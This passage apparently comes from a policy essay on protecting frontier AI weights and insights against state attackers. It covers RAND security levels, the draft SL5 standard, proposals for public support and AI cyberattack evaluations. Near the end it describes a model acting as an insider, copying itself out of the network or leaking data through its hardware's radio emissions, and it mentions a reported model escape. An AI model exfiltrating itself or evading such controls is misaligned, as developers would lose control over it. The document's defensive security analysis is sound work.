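RAND's lists describe what a secure developer would have in place but don't specify most of the engineering. Thiergart and colleagues try to supply those details in their *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, has 43 controls in 10 families, which add to a catalogue of security controls that US government agencies already use. Level 5 also requires many controls that the draft leaves to later versions.

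The draft selects these 43 because they take years to prepare. A company can change its password rules in a week, but it can't quickly put up a shielded building or train a department to investigate employees. Chips take the longest to influence because the chip maker has to design security features in before production starts. The draft calls for AI chips that block the rest of the computer from accessing their memory, run only approved code and resist physical tampering. A developer that asks for these features once the chips are on sale has to wait for a later generation.

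The aim is to give developers the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and let them switch to it within six months of deciding they need it. A company would pay for the buildings and chips in advance but accept the daily restrictions only if they became necessary. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about when states will try hardest, but it assumes that a company will recognize the need six months ahead, and a state that wants the weights has every reason to start earlier.

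The facilities resemble the sealed rooms in which US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. They have no windows unless a safety code requires them, and people enter through a chamber with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind an employee. All equipment uses wired connections. The racks that hold the model have their own shielding, which weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Cables that carry the model's traffic out of the secure area run through hardened, alarmed conduits, even though the traffic is encrypted.

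Only staff in the highest of five sensitivity levels may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Each employee fills in a long questionnaire modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. The company rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

The draft's most consequential choice is to give the public no access to any part of the network that holds the protected model. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer whose models do most of its AI research, so a model is worth more to the company in internal use than on sale. Such a developer could keep its best model on the isolated network and sell access to weaker ones on ordinary servers. This avoids the unsolved problem of protecting a model while serving it to the public, but it offers little to a company that needs the income from its best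 model.

The draft leaves open whether any encryption equipment can protect a long-distance link against a state, even with two devices from different manufacturers in a row. It also leaves open whether certification of a company's buildings means much when it comes from the company's own security chief, as the draft allows, instead of the government inspectors who would normally do it. Privacy laws in Illinois and in California, where much of the industry works, may restrict how closely a company can monitor its employees.

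### What only a government can supply

The limits of private vetting may be the hardest of these gaps to close. A company can check a candidate's references and debts, but it can't search an intelligence agency's files for the candidate's contacts. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers to vet people well enough.

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that the US government's clearance process was too slow for AI companies, and she informally estimated that a very high proportion of their technical staff were not US citizens. She argued that many of these people could not be replaced, so the industry needs a new kind of check that foreign engineers can pass. If level 5 excluded them, the company would lose experts whom a rival could then hire.

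*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which Nevo wrote for the American think tank IFP, contains the most detailed plan for public support. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, argues that companies left to themselves will spend too little on security, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and because a company that spends heavily falls behind competitors that don't.

Nevo wants the White House to coordinate two to three years of work on hardware, software, personnel, facilities and shared security operations. Government researchers would develop tools to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. The Commerce Department would trace where AI hardware components come from. Every three months, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems by attacking them with unreported software flaws, break-ins and deception. Commercial testers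 cannot fully imitate these attacks.

He would build the data centres in stages. The first prototypes would run finished models but not train large new ones. They could also serve as an emergency shelter for a model whose developer discovered after training that it was dangerous enough to need one. Full-scale centres would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and companies would help run them, as with the American national laboratories.

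Nevo stresses that developing these tools would not in itself slow AI down, because nobody would have to use them straight away. That is true of research into better tools, but less so of building secure data centres, which compete with ordinary ones for chips, electricity and engineers.

No US federal law appears to require a private AI developer to be able to withstand a foreign state. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a description of how they secure unreleased weights, but sets no minimum standard for that security. The defence budget law for 2026 requires the Defense Department to draw up security requirements for the AI it buys. These apply to a developer only through its contracts. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for standards for highly secure AI data centres, but for military and intelligence use.

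### How close developers are

Outside estimates put the leading companies well below level 5. In May 2025, Thiergart placed most of them between levels 2 and 3. Nevo wrote that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. The SL5 standard gives no estimate, but its timetable implies that nobody has reached level 5 yet. These judgements agree, though they come from a small group of people who work on the same problem and use the same scale.

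The companies' public commitments have also been modest. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any specific measures for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both descriptions date from 2025, and a public commitment is only a minimum, so actual security may be better. Anthropic makes a more specific claim for its ASL-3 measures, but that claim excludes states that target the company.

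AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025 with a separate security forecast, makes a prediction that can be compared with events. In early 2026, its fictional leading developer is at security level 2 and working hard to reach level 3, but is still far from being able to defend against states. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of the developer's best model with help from an insider.

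The first part of the forecast has held up fairly well. Anthropic claimed protection against most criminal groups a little earlier than the scenario assumed, but no developer is known to have claimed protection against a state's top-priority operation. Neither the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 nor the charge over a hidden recorder at the company suggests that the forecast was too pessimistic. The predicted theft is four months away, and no developer of a closed frontier model has confirmed one.

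### Whether any defence could work

RAND's experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. At one extreme, some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against everybody. At the other, some said no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The list of level 5 measures is therefore better understood as a compromise than as a tested design.

People who think these measures would work usually have a limited goal in mind. Some AI researchers have proposed that "state-proof" should mean a top-priority attempt to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing over two years. Two years may be enough to protect the commercial value of one model, because newer models will have overtaken it by then. But a developer also has to protect each successor. If the chance of preventing theft is 85 percent in each two-year period, the chance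 of getting through six years without a theft is about 61 percent.

Sceptics reply that even this can't be achieved for a file that computers use every day. Unlike an archived model, a working one has to exist in readable form inside thousands of chips, which run software and need technicians to repair them. Sceptics also doubt that companies would adopt the measures needed. In their experience, an organisation told that it needs complete isolation tends to choose something cheaper and call it equivalent.

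RAND's summary of level 5 calls for a "completely isolated network" but also for strict limits on that network's external connections, which implies that it may have some. It also makes an exception for production copies, which would cover the machines that a thief might find easiest to reach. The SL5 draft has no such exception, so it is more secure, but a company with paying customers is less likely to adopt it in full.

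Better hardware might narrow the disagreement. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls protecting weights against the most capable adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security and proposes dedicated hardware to do it. Such hardware would leave fewer places where the weights are readable. Its users would still have to trust whoever designed and made it, and the SL5 draft warns that someone who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass all other protections.

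On protecting insights, the experts disagreed mainly about physical security. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were necessary or worth the money, while most from intelligence considered them essential against a state. The two groups may be thinking of different incidents. Someone who investigates intrusions into companies mostly sees stolen passwords and unpatched software, whereas an intelligence officer may know of bugging operations that never became public.

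The intelligence experts have the better case on insights, because a hidden microphone needs to catch only a few sentences. The cybersecurity view is more persuasive on weights, since stray radio signals could leak a key but not a whole model. Both sides were small, with three experts in human intelligence and one in radio attacks among the 20 people whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted.

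Security measures can also be useful even if a state could defeat them, because each improvement makes theft more expensive and leaves fewer states willing to pay for it. A state would hardly spend the $1 billion that RAND assumes its strongest attackers have just to avoid the cost of training a model. It would do so for military or political reasons, or because it couldn't get the chips to train its own. Some of the states put off by the expense will use cheaper methods, such as hiring the developer's engineers or distilling its models. RAND warns that investing against one kind of attack doesn't make up for gaps elsewhere. If a developer seals its weights perfectly but its staff talk freely, spies will mostly go after what the staff know instead.

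Thiergart gives another reason to keep these measures even if foreign rivals catch up. Once AI systems do much of the research, she argues, a rival that is level with the leader gains more from sabotaging the leader's models than from stealing them. Many of the same measures would also help against sabotage, because an intruder has to reach the weights to alter them.

### The cost to research

Under the level 4 rules that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, researchers would need approval to publish or post on social media, and would be searched when they left secure rooms. At level 5, they could discuss the most sensitive insights only in approved places, so working from home would end.

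Protecting insights is more burdensome than protecting weights, because the restrictions have to cover everyone's ordinary work, not just the few people who look after a file. Thiergart said that compartments as strict as those of US intelligence programmes would have prohibitive costs for AI developers. She also thought it would be extremely hard to persuade leading engineers to move to remote data centres. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still rely on compartments, and they consider housing staff on site. Both positions are reasonable, and together they suggest that level 5 is further away for insights than for weights.

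A rough calculation shows when tighter security is worth slower research. Suppose a developer is eight months ahead of its rivals and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. Security that slows research by 10 percent sets the developer back 1.2 months a year. That is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 15 percentage points, because 15 percent of eight months is 1.2 months. If it slows research by 30 percent, the reduction has to exceed 45 points.

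A company that counted only the value of its own lead could reasonably accept the first trade-off and refuse the second. But if thieves could use the model to develop weapons, the public would bear most of the harm, and much smaller reductions in risk would justify the measures. This calculation puts numbers to Nevo's argument for government involvement.

Nobody has measured how much these rules slow work in practice. Only one of the 20 participants in the 2026 study had expertise in AI research, so the people who would work under the rules had little input into its estimates of the slowdown.

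The measures would also reduce openness, a harm that estimates of delay in months don't include. Researchers who can't publish or attend conferences have less chance to learn from outsiders, and some will prefer an employer that allows both. A company that reviews research for trade secrets before publication may also hold back findings that would embarrass it. A developer could limit these harms by applying the strictest rules to only a few projects, as long as it doesn't keep adding more.

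### When the attackers use AI

RAND defines its attackers by people, time and money, and AI changes how much skilled work a given sum can buy. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart described a recent case in which someone used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system on most servers. People in the field had considered that a fairly difficult task for a model.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured how well models carry out whole attacks on practice networks called cyber ranges. One range imitates a company's network, and taking it over requires 32 steps, or about 14 hours of a human expert's time. In March 2026 the institute reported that, with a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (released in 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) completed 9.8. The best single run,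 on a larger budget, reached step 22. In April the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

These attacks are also cheap. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59 percent and required no extra skill from the person running the attack. At an illustrative $15 per million tokens, the larger budget costs $1,500, well within the $10,000 that RAND assigns to a lone professional hacker.

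The practice networks had no staff watching for intruders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. A well-run AI company would have both defenders and alarms. The models also did much worse on a second practice network that imitated an industrial control system, where none of those in the March comparison completed more than three of the seven steps. So the results provide little evidence about whether AI could defeat a level 5 facility, but they suggest that a company at level 2 can no longer assume that only skilled people will break into its network.

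The most capable governments already have excellent hackers, but such people are scarce, so these governments reserve their largest operations for a handful of targets. If AI does part of the hackers' work, they could run more operations of the same quality and might target developers they once considered too minor.

Defenders can use the same models, but Nevo worries that they will do so more slowly. An attacker can try a new tool the day it appears, while a company has to test it, approve it and fit it into systems that mustn't fail. His own essay offers some evidence against this worry, citing a rise in the share of companies with AI-powered security systems from 17 percent in May 2023 to 55 percent in August 2024. But companies must still repair what these systems find, and Nevo notes that a leading laboratory may have up to billions of lines of code to check.

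AI developers should do better than most defenders because they have their newest models before anyone else does and can search their own source code for flaws before an attacker sees the finished program. Models may also make it cheaper to rewrite old software in safer form or to prove it correct, which RAND's highest security levels require and few companies can afford today. These gains will take time, and thieves can exploit the delay.

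How much AI helps the attacker also depends on the kind of defence. A more capable program can find more flaws in a firewall, but it can't push more data through a cable than the cable will carry. Malware on an isolated network can't reach a powerful model outside, although it might find one running inside. Physical barriers should therefore lose less of their effectiveness than software ones. Defences that rely on people may lose the most, because AI makes it easy to write convincing messages, invent job applicants and work out which of a thousand employees might be open to an offer. That would weaken protection for insights more than for weights.

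Thiergart and colleagues also treat a model as a form of insider if it tries to copy itself out of the developer's network or works for an attacker. They think an advanced model might send data by varying the radio emissions of its own hardware, which is one reason for the shielded racks. Many defences against spies would also hinder such a model, but the first version of the standard contains none designed specifically to stop one.

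The standard is meant for companies whose models do most of the research, and those models have to work with the company's unpublished methods. If a company trains a model on those methods, a state that stole the weights would also get much of the know-how the company had tried to confine to a few employees.
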